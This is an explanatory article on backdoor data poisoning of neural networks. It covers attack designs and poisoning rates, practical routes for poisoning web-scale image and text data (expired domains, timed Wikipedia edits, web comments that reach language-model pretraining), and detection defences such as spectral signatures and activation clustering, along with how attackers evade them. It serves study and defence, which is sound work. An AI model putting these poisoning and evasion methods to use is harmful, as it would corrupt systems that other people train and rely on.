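# Backdoor data poisoning and the assumption that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data

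## What is a backdoor data-poisoning attack?

A backdoor data-poisoning attack targets a machine-learning system through its training data. The attacker adds or alters a small number of training examples so that the trained network works normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer the attacker chose whenever an input contains a trigger, which can be a certain pattern, word or other property. The first demonstrations, in 2017, targeted image classifiers. Later work extends to object detection, video and language models.

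Defending against such an attack mostly means finding the altered examples among the unaltered ones. Many detection methods search the data for whatever affects the network most and treat that as the attack. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) makes the explicit assumption that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. A feature is any property that an input has or lacks, and its strength is roughly how much the network's output changes when one more example with that property is added to the training set. How well this assumption holds depends on how the attacks work.

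### What a classifier learns

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset for backdoor research, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels with a label that names its class. There are ten classes, such as bird, frog and horse, with 5,000 training images each. A neural network uses a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, to turn the pixel values into one score per class, and it picks the class with the highest score.

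Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the labelled class a low probability and close to zero when it gives that class a high one. If $F_\Theta$ is the network with parameters $\Theta$, and $(x_i, y_i)$ are the training images with their labels, training looks for

$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_\Theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}(F_\Theta(x_i), y_i).$$

Training adjusts the network in small steps, each based on a few randomly chosen examples. The examples that the network currently gets wrong have the most influence on the next step.

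Nothing in this formula refers to birds or frogs. If most photographs of aeroplanes contain blue sky, blue sky helps to lower the loss, so the network will probably use it. The network can use any correlation between pixels and labels in this way, whether or not a person would think it relevant, and a backdoor attack adds one more.

### A red square on CIFAR-10

In a simple example from Khaddaj and colleagues, the attacker picks 500 CIFAR-10 training images at random (1% of the training set), pastes a small red square into each one, and changes all their labels to class 0. About 50 of these images already belonged to class 0. The other 450 or so, which show horses, frogs, trucks and so on, now have the wrong label. The attacker leaves the remaining 49,500 images unchanged.

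The victim now trains a network on the whole set. The network learns from the untouched images as usual, but the content of the 450 mislabelled images doesn't match their labels. A network that has learned to recognise horses gives a high score to "horse" when the label is 0, so the loss is large. A single rule, that a red square means class 0, removes the loss on all 450 images at once, so the network doesn't have to memorise them one by one. The rule barely raises the loss on the other images, because hardly any correctly labelled image has a red square.

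At test time the attacker adds the square to any photograph, say of a horse, and submits it. If the attack has worked, the network classifies the photograph as class 0. It still classifies the same photograph without the square as a horse.

Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the poisoned dataset. Networks trained on halves with more poisoned examples assigned class 0 more firmly to images with the square, but their output on clean images stayed the same.

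### The formal definition and the usual measurements

The general definition, also from Khaddaj and colleagues, starts with a clean training set $S$ of input-label pairs $z = (x, y)$ and an attack budget $\alpha$, the share of the set that the attacker may change. The attacker chooses a subset $S_P$ to poison, with $|S_P| \le \alpha |S|$, and a trigger function $\tau$, which alters an example and can change its label. The poisoned examples $P = \tau(S_P)$ replace $S_P$, the remaining examples $S_C$ stay unchanged, and the victim trains on $S_C \cup P$. In the red-square example, $\alpha$ is 0.01, and $\tau$ pastes the square and sets the label to 0.

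Write $\mathrm{Perf}(A \to B)$ for the average performance, on the examples in $B$, of a network trained on $A$, and let $S'$ be a set of inputs that the attacker cares about. The attacker has two goals:

- **Effectiveness:** $\mathrm{Perf}(S_C \cup P \to \tau(S'))$ is large. Since $\tau$ rewrites labels too, good performance on $\tau(S')$ means agreement with the attacker's label.
- **Imperceptibility:** $\mathrm{Perf}(S_C \cup P \to S') \approx \mathrm{Perf}(S \to S')$. On clean inputs, the poisoning makes no noticeable difference.

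The second name is a little misleading. It concerns the behaviour of the trained network, and the definition sets no condition on what the trigger looks like, so even a bright red square on 500 images can satisfy it.

Experiments usually report one number for each goal. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the network assigns to the target class, the label the attacker wants. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Tsipras, Turner and Mądry, 2019) counts only test images from the other classes, since images from the target class should get that label even without the trigger. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the rate over all test inputs, so an accurate ten-class network with no backdoor would score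 about 10%.

The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that is poisoned, but some authors report the share of the target class instead. Poisoning 6% of one of CIFAR-10's ten equal classes poisons only 0.6% of the dataset.

Two further measures matter for defences. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, also reports how often triggered inputs get their true class, because a network that no longer gives the target class may still give a wrong one. For detectors that rank training examples by how suspicious they are, the common score is the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly drawn poisoned example ranks above a randomly drawn clean one. A perfect ranking scores 100% and a random one 50%.

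### What the attacker controls

The threat model defines what the attacker can and cannot do. Here, the attacker can tamper only with the training data. The victim chooses the architecture, trains the network and keeps the parameters, so after training the attacker can only submit inputs to the network. The defender has the entire training set but does not know which examples are poisoned, how many there are, or whether there are any.

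Attackers can also install a backdoor in other ways. Wu and colleagues distinguish data poisoning from attacks in which the attacker also runs the training and can therefore fit the trigger and the parameters to each other. Abbasi and colleagues describe attackers who edit the parameters of a finished network before its release, or flip single bits in the memory of the machine that runs it. Such tampering may leave no trace in the training data, in which case no search of the data will find it.

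A backdoor lets an attacker control the network's output on any input they can add the trigger to. Older kinds of data poisoning aim instead to make the network perform worse overall or to get one particular test input misclassified.

### From BadNets to clean labels

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the paper that started the field, assumed a stronger attacker than one who can only poison data. In its scenario, a customer outsources training to a cloud provider, which returns a network with a backdoor. The provider could change the training settings or even write the parameters by hand. The paper mainly used data poisoning, though, and later work kept that method after moving away from the outsourcing scenario.

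Gu and colleagues first tested the attack on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using one bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. In every case, the network classified more than 99.9% of triggered images as the attacker's chosen digit, and its error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. They then used American traffic signs, with a sticker the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. For each of three sticker designs, the network classified more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

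Later the same year, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) studied an attacker who does not control training and knows neither the network nor the rest of the training data. In its face recognition experiments, one trigger was a pair of purple sunglasses, meant to make the model identify any wearer as one chosen person. Adding 57 poisoned images to a training set of about 600,000 gave an attack success rate above 90%. The poisoning rate of less than 0.01% understates the size of the attack, because the poisoned images all went into one class. The dataset has 1,283 people, so the average person has fewer than 500 images, and the poisoned ones would make up something like a tenth of an average-sized target class.

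The stop-sign and sunglasses attacks are dirty-label attacks, meaning that the poisoned examples have wrong labels. Someone who inspects the data can spot these labels. Tsipras and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank the images in a CIFAR-10 training set by loss. The training set had 100 poisoned images, and about 20 of them were among the 300 images with the highest loss. A person who looks through those 300 will notice that several images labeled "bird" don't show birds.

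An attacker might respond by putting the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, so that every label is correct. This is called a clean-label attack, and in this naive form it hardly works. Even with the trigger on a quarter of the target class, Tsipras and colleagues got an attack success rate above 50% for only one of the ten classes. The network can learn to classify a bird image correctly from the bird alone, and once it does, using the trigger barely reduces the loss further.

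They concluded that the poisoned images have to be hard to classify by their content. So before adding the trigger, they altered the images slightly, enough to mislead a network without making a person doubt the label. With 75 such images, the attack success rate passed 50% on half of the classes. To test their explanation, they measured the loss on the poisoned images throughout training, with and without the trigger. The loss was low with the trigger but stayed high to the end without it, which showed that the network was classifying these images by the trigger.

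Clean-label attacks now need far fewer poisoned images. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a faint checkerboard pattern as the trigger and leaves the images otherwise unchanged. Neighbouring pixels in natural photographs tend to be similar, so a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel is statistically unusual even when it is barely visible. On CIFAR-10, 20 poisoned images, or 0.04% of the training set, gave an attack success rate of up to 95.72%. On a dataset with 100 classes, 520 poisoned images gave a rate of just over 83%. Those images made up 0.4% of the training set, but about 40% of the target class if the classes are of equal size.

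### How the poisoning rate affects success

Gu and colleagues noted that their digit attack worked with poisoned images making up only 10% of the training set. By 2021, attacks were working with much smaller fractions. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) tested six attacks on CIFAR-10 at different poisoning rates, and at 0.5%, or 250 images, four of the six succeeded nearly 100% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues had already got the BadNets attack to work on the same dataset with about 75 images, or 0.15%.

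An attack's success depends on the trigger and the choice of images to poison, as well as the poisoning rate. Khaddaj and colleagues ran dirty-label attacks with two different triggers, neither of them the red square. At a poisoning rate of 1.5%, one succeeded on 88% of triggered images and the other on 50%. At 5%, the figures were 96% and 99%. Wu and colleagues found that the choice of images matters mainly at low rates. They saw an effect at 1% and hardly any at 10%.

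Without a defence, an attack's success mostly rises with the poisoning rate. But Wu and colleagues found that when the defender trains the finished network further on a small set of trusted images, success first rises with the poisoning rate and then falls sharply. They suggest that a heavily poisoned network fits the clean data less well before this extra training, so the training changes its parameters more and removes the backdoor. An attacker therefore has a reason to keep the poisoning rate low besides avoiding detection.

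Li and colleagues propose viewing training on poisoned data as two simultaneous tasks, which would explain why so few poisoned examples are enough. The loss is the sum of a term for the clean examples and a term for the poisoned ones. The model has to learn to sort varied photographs into ten classes to reduce the clean term, but it can usually reduce the poisoned term by linking one pattern to one label, which is far easier to learn.

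### Why ordinary validation misses the attack

People who train a network normally test it on validation data, which is held out from training, and accept it if its accuracy is high enough. Validation images from a trustworthy source do not contain the trigger, and without the trigger a backdoored network is about as accurate as a normal one. In the traffic-sign experiments of Gu and colleagues, the network without a backdoor had an average accuracy of 90.0% on clean images, and the three backdoored networks had 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%. The first and third of these are too close to 90.0% for accuracy alone to reveal the backdoor.

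Validating on a held-out part of the poisoned dataset would not reveal the backdoor either. In the red-square case, about 1% of the held-out images would have the square and the label 0, the network would answer 0, and the validation script would count these answers as correct. Testing for the trigger directly would work, but the defender does not know what it is, and there are too many possible patterns to try them all.

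### Getting poisoned examples into a web-scale dataset

Chen and colleagues imagined the attacker of a face-recognition system as an insider on the team that collects the data. The largest training sets come from the open web, where there is no such team to join. For years, researchers mostly assumed that an attacker could poison these sets somehow. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) worked out how an attacker could do this.

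Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the domains have since expired, and whoever buys one controls what later downloads from it contain. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control over 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of some 400 million captioned images. Earlier attacks on such data had needed about that share. The buyer cannot change the captions, so Carlini and colleagues tested whether changing the images alone is enough. They replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of the dataset, and in 60% of cases got the trained network to misclassify a chosen image. Because this attack targeted single images and used no trigger, it shows that data can be poisoned this way but is weaker evidence about backdoors.

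Attackers can also poison Wikipedia data by timing their edits. Training sets use periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, and the snapshot process visits articles in a predictable order. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but a malicious edit made just before the visit stays in the snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get such edits into 6.5% of English articles. This estimate ignores account bans and limits on the number of edits, which would lower the figure considerably in practice.

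They also looked in LAION-400M and a smaller dataset for signs that anyone had already bought domains for this purpose, and found none. Six of the datasets they examined have since begun to publish cryptographic hashes, fingerprints that reveal any change to an image. But a strict hash check also discards images whose changes are harmless. Of 2.9 million images from one 2018 dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, and the check would discard the rest. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper did not include hashes.

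More recent work concerns text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) asked whether comments under web pages end up in the training data of language models. They simulated this on saved pages, without posting on live sites. Of the pages they sampled, 3.4% had a comment section. Converting the pages to plain text preserved 71.9% of the comments they inserted, and 5.5% of those got past the filters that remove low-quality pages. Combining these rates, a comment would get through on about 0.13% of pages. Advertisements, the other route they tried, do not work because their content never reaches the extracted text.

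The 0.13% figure is probably too high, because it is based on the assumptions that an attacker can post in every comment section and that moderators delete no spam. Even so, Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need to post on between 100,000 and a million pages to place 250 poisoned documents, which has been enough to backdoor a language model. Automated posting could reach that many pages.

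## Why can a trigger not be told apart from an ordinary feature?

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that defences cannot, in general, find poisoned examples by looking for ones that don't fit in with the rest. Many defences try to do this with tools from robust statistics, the branch of statistics that deals with partly corrupted data. These tools can find bad data points because they assume something about what the good ones look like, but nobody has such a description for natural photographs. A trigger is therefore one more feature among the many that photographs already have, and nothing in the data alone distinguishes it from the others.

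### What robust statistics assumes

In the standard setting, a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the data comes from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and an adversary chooses the remaining $\varepsilon$. The defender wants to find the adversary's points, or at least to compute something useful despite them.

Suppose 990 of 1,000 measurements come from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the adversary has set the other ten to 8. This bell curve produces a value of 8 or above less than once in a trillion draws, so a defender who knows that the clean data follow it can safely delete the ten points. Without that knowledge, the deletion is much harder to justify, because 1% of the population might really measure 8.

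Practical methods do not need data that follows an exact bell curve, and may assume only that extreme values are about as rare as they would be under one. But they need some condition of this kind, and it is unclear what it would be for images. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and there is no formula for which combinations of them make a likely photograph. Image datasets also contain many small, unusual groups that belong there, such as photographs of a rare dog breed. A defender who deletes whatever is unusual will delete these too, and the network will get worse at recognising the breed.

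Finding a separate group in the data doesn't establish whether a feature is a trigger either. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) points out that a clustering algorithm divides data into groups even when all the data come from one homogeneous population. The differences between the groups can then look large, because the algorithm formed the groups to be different.

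Suppose 1% of the cats in a dataset of photographs wear hats. An attacker may have added all the hats, or the cats may have worn them in the original photographs. If the photographs are the same in both cases, a detector that sees only the dataset must give the same answer in both, so it is wrong in one of them. Khaddaj and colleagues support this argument with experiments in which an ordinary feature works as a trigger, but they do not state it as a theorem.

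### Hats and tennis balls

Khaddaj and colleagues ran both of their experiments on ImageNet, a dataset of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. For the first, they pasted hats rendered with 3D graphics software onto varying numbers of cat photographs and left the labels unchanged. In their own summary of the work, they report that a network trained on this dataset most often predicted "cat" for images with a hat.

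This is a clean-label attack with a hat as the trigger, yet the training set contains only correctly labelled photographs, some of which show a cat in a hat. The pasted hats look somewhat artificial, but better photo editing or an image generator could probably fix that.

The experiment is evidence that such a trigger can work, but weaker evidence that it works well. With 1,000 classes, a class can be the most common prediction even if the network predicts it for fewer than half of the images. The network can also recognise most of the cats without using the hat, so the design resembles the naive clean-label attack that Turner, Tsipras and Mądry found to be weak in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*.

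The tennis-ball experiment used unmodified training data. Most photographs in ImageNet's "tennis ball" class contain a small yellow ball. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted a small yellow circle onto photographs from other classes at test time, and the network reliably classified them as "tennis ball". Anyone who knows about the yellow circle has the same kind of control over the network as the attacker with the red square. But anyone who searched the training set for the cause would find only genuine photographs of tennis balls.

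### Triggers in normally trained networks

There are other cases like the tennis ball. *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) presents a scanner that examines a trained network for backdoors. The scanner raises the activation of one internal unit at a time and checks whether the score of a single class jumps for every input. If so, it uses optimisation to construct a small pattern that has the same effect when added to an image. The paper tests the scanner on 177 networks with a planted backdoor and 144 without.

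For some of the CIFAR-10 networks without a planted backdoor, the scanner found patterns that moved 80% of the images into one class. Two of these patterns moved images into the "deer" class and looked like antlers. Most deer in CIFAR-10 have antlers, so the networks had learned to rely on them.

Khaddaj and colleagues cite this as evidence that adding antlers to an image makes networks more likely to classify it as a deer. That description is slightly loose, because the patterns were generated by optimisation and were not real antlers pasted onto images. The 80% is also an extreme case. Among 20 clean networks of one design, two reached it and most stayed below 65%. The scanner had only one image per class, so each of these percentages comes from at most ten images.

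In another experiment in the same paper, Liu and colleagues planted a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 network, with a yellow rectangle as the trigger and "airplane" as the target class. They then ran Neural Cleanse, an older scanner that searches for a small pattern that moves all inputs into a given class. In about 60% of runs it found something close to the yellow rectangle, and in the other 40% it found something that looked like an aeroplane's wing. The result depended only on the random starting point of the search.

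Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, ran a much larger search on 54 normally trained networks downloaded from public sources, 40 for images and 14 for text. For each of many known backdoor attacks, they looked for a trigger of the same form that would work on an unpoisoned network. They counted a trigger only if it was no larger than the original attack's. Some such limit is essential because every class has a trigger if the trigger may cover the whole input, as Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020) note in *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*.

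Each of the 54 networks had at least one of these inherent backdoors, and together they had 315. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made one ImageNet network assign 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images to the target class. A planted patch that Tao and colleagues used for comparison covered 4.6%. The single word "tomatoes" could change a text classifier's label for about 90% of film reviews.

Some forms of trigger worked better than others. The table gives the average attack success rate on 20 clean CIFAR-10 networks for five of the eleven forms that Tao and colleagues tried on images.

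| Form of trigger | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Half of the image replaced with half of another image | 99.95% |
| Small patch | 88.3% |
| Pattern blended into the whole image | 86.4% |
| Colour or style filter | 68.0% |
| Slight warping of lines | 31.5% |

The top row is unsurprising, as Tao and colleagues admit, because half an aeroplane is good evidence that an image shows an aeroplane. They conclude from the bottom row that warping backdoors do not arise without poisoning, so a network that reliably responds to warping would be suspicious. At least one kind of planted trigger therefore differs from anything they found in clean networks.

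Tao and colleagues trace inherent backdoors mainly to the training data. They trained three networks, each on a different random 80% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and constructed a patch for each. All three patches consisted mostly of blue pixels, and each worked on the other two networks 81% to 96% of the time. Other triggers seem to depend more on the network. Patches made for a standard image network looked like random pixels and rarely worked on a vision transformer, which has a different architecture. A patch made for the transformer showed features of the target class and worked on both networks, with success rates of 80% and 72%.

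These results show that a working trigger is not proof of an attack. Three existing scanners found 24, 53 and 65 patch triggers in the same clean networks, all of which would be false alarms to a defender looking for an attacker. The results are weaker evidence for Khaddaj and colleagues' claim about training sets, because a pattern found by optimisation may not occur in any training image. In that case, there are no examples that a detector could confuse with poisoned ones.

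In *Statistical Adversaries*, Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026) started from the data instead, searching ImageNet for patterns strongly linked to certain labels and using statistical controls to remove chance correlations. The remaining patterns changed networks' predictions predictably, although nobody had inserted them. This result is closer to the tennis ball example and to the claim about datasets.

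### How far the argument reaches

If the argument is right, no method can use the data alone to pick out the poisoned examples in every possible dataset. Real attacks may still be detectable. In the red-square attack, about 450 images have labels that contradict their content, and anyone who assumes that a picture of a horse should be labeled "horse" can find them. This is an assumption about the data, but a reasonable one for CIFAR-10.

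An assumption that is obvious for one dataset can be false for another. On traffic signs, a few strokes of paint distinguish a limit of 30 from a limit of 80, so a defender can't assume that a small mark should never change the label, even if that seems safe for other photographs. In practice, the defender has to judge how well an assumption fits the dataset and the attacks that people are likely to try.

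One could also object that the origin of a trigger doesn't matter. If a yellow circle controls the network, the defender should want to remove that weakness whoever caused it. Tao and colleagues take roughly this view, and they define a backdoor without reference to its origin. They retrained a CIFAR-10 network on patch triggers that they generated during training, which lowered the success rate of patches from 95% to 27% and accuracy on clean images from 93.1% to 91.0%.

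A feature's origin matters a great deal, though, to a defender who filters the training data. Deleting the 500 images with a red square does almost no harm, but removing the photographs with a small yellow ball would eliminate most of the tennis-ball class.

### What outside information adds

Since the data alone are not enough, the defender must add something to them. Correct labels from a trusted source are the most useful addition against dirty-label attacks, but they don't help against the hats, because a person who relabels every photograph will still label each cat with a hat "cat".

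People can also judge which features ought to matter. Tao and colleagues require that a trigger not change how a human would classify the input. Adding antlers to a frog counts as a trigger because the animal is still a frog, but replacing the frog with a deer does not. The yellow circle is a harder case, since a photograph of a dog with a yellow circle on it arguably shows a dog and a tennis ball. Tao and colleagues could not include human judgement in their optimisation, so they instead limited how much the trigger could change the image or its features, which is again an assumption about what triggers look like.

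A defender who was told that the network treats hats as a sign of cats could judge that hats are irrelevant, but no single photograph shows that the network has learned this. The defender would also reject many features that no attacker planted, such as the blue sky behind aeroplanes, because they would be judging whether a feature is relevant, not whether an attacker planted it.

A clean reference set gives stronger evidence of tampering. Suppose 5% of the cats in the suspect dataset wear hats, but only 0.1% of those in a trusted dataset do. In a sample of 2,000 cats from each, the defender should find about 100 hats in the suspect set and two in the trusted one. This comparison works even if the hats look natural and the labels are correct. But the defender has to think of counting hats, or have a method that compares many features at once. The two datasets also have to come from similar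 sources, because a single website with many photos of cats in costumes could produce the same difference.

Some defences use a small clean set without comparing frequencies. *BaDExpert* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2023) takes a network that may have a backdoor and briefly trains a copy of it on clean images with deliberately wrong labels. The copy can no longer classify ordinary images but still responds to the trigger. If the two networks agree on an input, it probably contains the trigger. The main tests covered twelve attacks, including two clean-label ones.

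That is encouraging, but both clean-label attacks add an artificial pattern to the images. The method relies on the backdoor being separate from the network's normal abilities. If the trigger is a feature that the network also uses to recognise ordinary images, as it might use antlers to recognise deer, the copy might well stop responding to both the trigger and those images.

Some attacks are also designed to work even when the defender has clean data. In distillation, a defence against backdoors, the defender uses trusted data to train a new network to imitate the suspect one. *INK* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack on this defence, with a trigger that exploits statistical features found naturally in all datasets. Trusted data contains these features too, so the new network can inherit the sensitivity to them. For the same reason, a reference set would not reveal the tennis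 ball.

### Four kinds of assumption

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume. Each kind of assumption also tells an attacker what to avoid.

- Some defences make an assumption about the network's internal representations, namely that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups there. An attacker who knows this can design poisoned examples that mix with the clean ones.
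- Others make an assumption about the trigger's shape or size. Neural Cleanse expects a small trigger. When Liu and colleagues tested it on one CIFAR-10 network design, it detected every backdoor with a trigger of up to 4% of the image, 40% of those with a trigger of 6%, and none with a larger one. The hat is another trigger that gets past such defences.
- A defence can also assume something about the effect of poisoned examples on training. Jin and colleagues assume that these examples do not improve the network's accuracy on clean ones. Suitable clean-label attacks violate this, since a correctly labelled bird with a trigger on it can still help the network to recognise birds. The strongest-feature assumption concerns the effect on training too, but it looks at how strongly examples with the trigger affect the network's output on one another.
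- The remaining defences make an assumption about the clean data. They suppose that features shared by many examples, more than the attacker can alter, are enough for good accuracy. This allows a guarantee against every attack up to a certain size. But real datasets also contain rare features that matter for accuracy, so a network that remains competitive gets a guarantee against only a small number of poisoned examples.

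## Do poisoned examples stand out in the network's internal representations?

Several early defences that work without trusted data look for poisoned examples in the network's internal activations instead of the pixels. A network computes many intermediate values for each input, and the values in one of its last layers, usually the last hidden one, form that input's latent representation. This vector can be far smaller than the image, with 64 numbers instead of 3,072 in one network that researchers often train on CIFAR-10.

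The final layer computes the class scores from the latent representation alone, so a trigger can turn "truck" into "bird" only if it changes the truck's representation. For a defender to find the poisoned truck in the "bird" class, its representation must also differ from those of real birds. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) named this assumption "latent separability" in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. It holds that the poisoned and clean examples of the target class form separate groups, while the examples of any other class form a single group.

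### Why the groups might separate

The usual explanation is that poisoned examples stand out because the network responds strongly to the trigger. A poisoned truck labeled "bird" still has wheels and a cab, and everything the network has learned about trucks counts against the label. To fit the label, the network has to respond to the trigger strongly enough to outweigh the rest of the image. The poisoned examples all share this response, which sets them apart from the real birds. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) argued in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* that training pushes a network to amplify the trigger because the trigger alone predicts the label so well. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) still gives much the same account.

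This is an early form of the strongest-feature assumption, although Tran and colleagues did not describe it that way. Their detector works only if poisoned examples differ from clean ones much more than clean ones differ among themselves, so the trigger has to cause more variation within the class than any natural property does. Khaddaj and colleagues later defined a feature's strength by its effect on the network's output, without reference to representations.

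Poisoned examples may also stand out for reasons that don't require a strong trigger. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that a poisoned example keeps the features of its original class. When the paper plotted the representations of handwritten digits, the poisoned ones lay close to clean examples of the digits they really showed. If this were the whole explanation, clean-label attacks would leave no separate group, since their poisoned images already belong to the target class. Qi and colleagues add that the network may learn the trigger as a shortcut, a rule unrelated to recognising objects. The network would then perform two unrelated tasks, and nothing in training makes the representations for one resemble those for the other.

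### Spectral signatures

The method of Tran and colleagues looks for the direction in which the representations of a class vary most. It has these steps:

1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset.
2. Take all $n$ examples with a given label and collect their representations $h_1, \dots, h_n$. Subtract the mean $\bar h$ from each.
3. Stack the centred vectors into a matrix and compute its top right singular vector $v$. This is the direction of greatest variation.
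4. Give each example the score $\tau_i = \left((h_i - \bar h)\cdot v\right)^2$, its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
5. Delete the examples with the highest scores. The number to delete is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples that the defender expects.
6. Do the same for every other class, then train a new network on what remains.

Suppose a class has ten examples, each represented by two numbers. The first number varies with the content of the image, and the second responds to the trigger. Of the eight clean examples, two lie at each of the points (3, 0.5), (3, −0.5), (−3, 0.5) and (−3, −0.5). The two poisoned examples both lie at (0, 10).

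The mean is (0, 2). The first number has variance 7.2 and the second has variance 16.2, and they are uncorrelated, so $v$ points along the second axis. The clean examples score $(0.5-2)^2 = 2.25$ or $(-0.5-2)^2 = 6.25$, and the poisoned ones score $(10-2)^2 = 64$. A defender who expects two poisoned examples deletes the three highest-scoring examples, which are both poisoned ones and one clean one.

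If the trigger has a weaker effect, so that the poisoned examples lie at (0, 4), the variance of the second number drops to 2.76 and $v$ points along the first axis instead. Every clean example now scores 9 and every poisoned one scores 0. The defender deletes three clean examples and no poisoned ones, which raises the poisoned share of the class from 20% to 29%.

Tran and colleagues proved a condition under which the method works. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the class, $\Delta$ the difference between the means of the clean and poisoned groups, and $\bar\Sigma$ the average of the two groups' covariances, weighted by the size of each group. The covariance of the whole class is then

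$$\bar\Sigma + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top.$$

The last term stretches the data along the line between the two means. If it is large enough, the top direction lies close to that line, and the scores separate the groups. It is enough that

$$\|\Delta\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is an upper bound on the variance of either group in any direction. Some threshold then misclassifies less than a share $\varepsilon$ of each group. At $\varepsilon = 10\%$ the means have to be about 7.7$\sigma$ apart, and at 1% about 24.5$\sigma$. Detection can succeed with smaller gaps, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Still, it shows the general relationship, which is that a smaller number of poisoned examples needs a stronger signal to be visible.

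In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a target class of 5,000. Adding poisoned car images to the cat class clearly increased the variation in its representations. The largest singular value rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031. In most runs, the method left ten or fewer poisoned images. In the worst run, it left 57 of 250, but retraining still reduced the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% for a network trained without the trigger.

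The same procedure failed on raw pixels, so amplification by the network seems necessary. Natural subgroups within a class did not stop the method from working. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", which made the clean examples more varied, and the poisoned cars still stood out.

### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues divide each class into two groups instead of ranking its examples. They take the activations of the last hidden layer, reduce them to ten dimensions, and run k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, with two clusters. Since k-means returns two clusters even for a clean class, the defender needs a way to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues proposed three tests:

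- **Retraining.** Leave one cluster out, train a new network on the rest, and let it classify the missing examples. If they are clean, it mostly agrees with their labels. If they are poisoned, it mostly assigns them to their original class.
- **Size.** Clean classes usually split into roughly equal halves, and at worst 70 to 30. A much smaller cluster is suspicious.
- **Fit.** The silhouette score compares the distance from each example to its own cluster with the distance to the other one. It is close to 1 for well-separated clusters and close to 0 for overlapping ones. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues suggested treating a class as poisoned above a threshold somewhere between 0.10 and 0.15.

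On handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, the clusters matched the poisoned and clean examples almost perfectly. On the digits, clustering the raw pixels instead was only 58.6% accurate when 10% of each class was poisoned. Retraining was the most reliable of the three tests, but it also took the most computation. The silhouette score was less convincing, since one poisoned class of traffic signs scored 0.09, the same as without poison.

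These were favourable conditions, with 10% to 33% of the target class poisoned in the main tests. Later results were worse. *PiDAn* (2022) found silhouette scores between 0.08 and 0.14 for both clean and poisoned classes, which leaves no usable threshold for telling them apart. In its experiments, spectral signatures removed less than half of the poisoned images on ImageNet and less than 30% on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. Results also depend on the method's settings. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) found that, for models of program code, the usual settings were not the best in two thirds of the attack scenarios.

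### SPECTRE

In the second version of the numerical case, the trigger moved the poisoned examples by 4 along an axis where clean examples vary by only 0.5. That shift is large for that axis, but the method missed it because the clean examples varied even more along the other axis. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that the poison in real networks also often lies in a direction in which the clean data hardly vary.

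Their remedy is to whiten the data first, which means rescaling it so that the clean examples vary equally in every direction. In the numerical case, this means dividing the first number by 3 and the second by 0.5. The clean examples move to (±1, ±1) and the poisoned ones to (0, 8). The top direction is now the second axis, along which the clean examples score 1 and the poisoned ones score 64.

Whitening requires the mean and covariance of the clean examples, but the defender doesn't know which examples are clean. Using the covariance of the whole class doesn't help. As *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) explains, whitening with that covariance gives the whole dataset, including the poison, the same variance in all directions, so there is no top direction left to find. Hayase and colleagues therefore use estimators from robust statistics.

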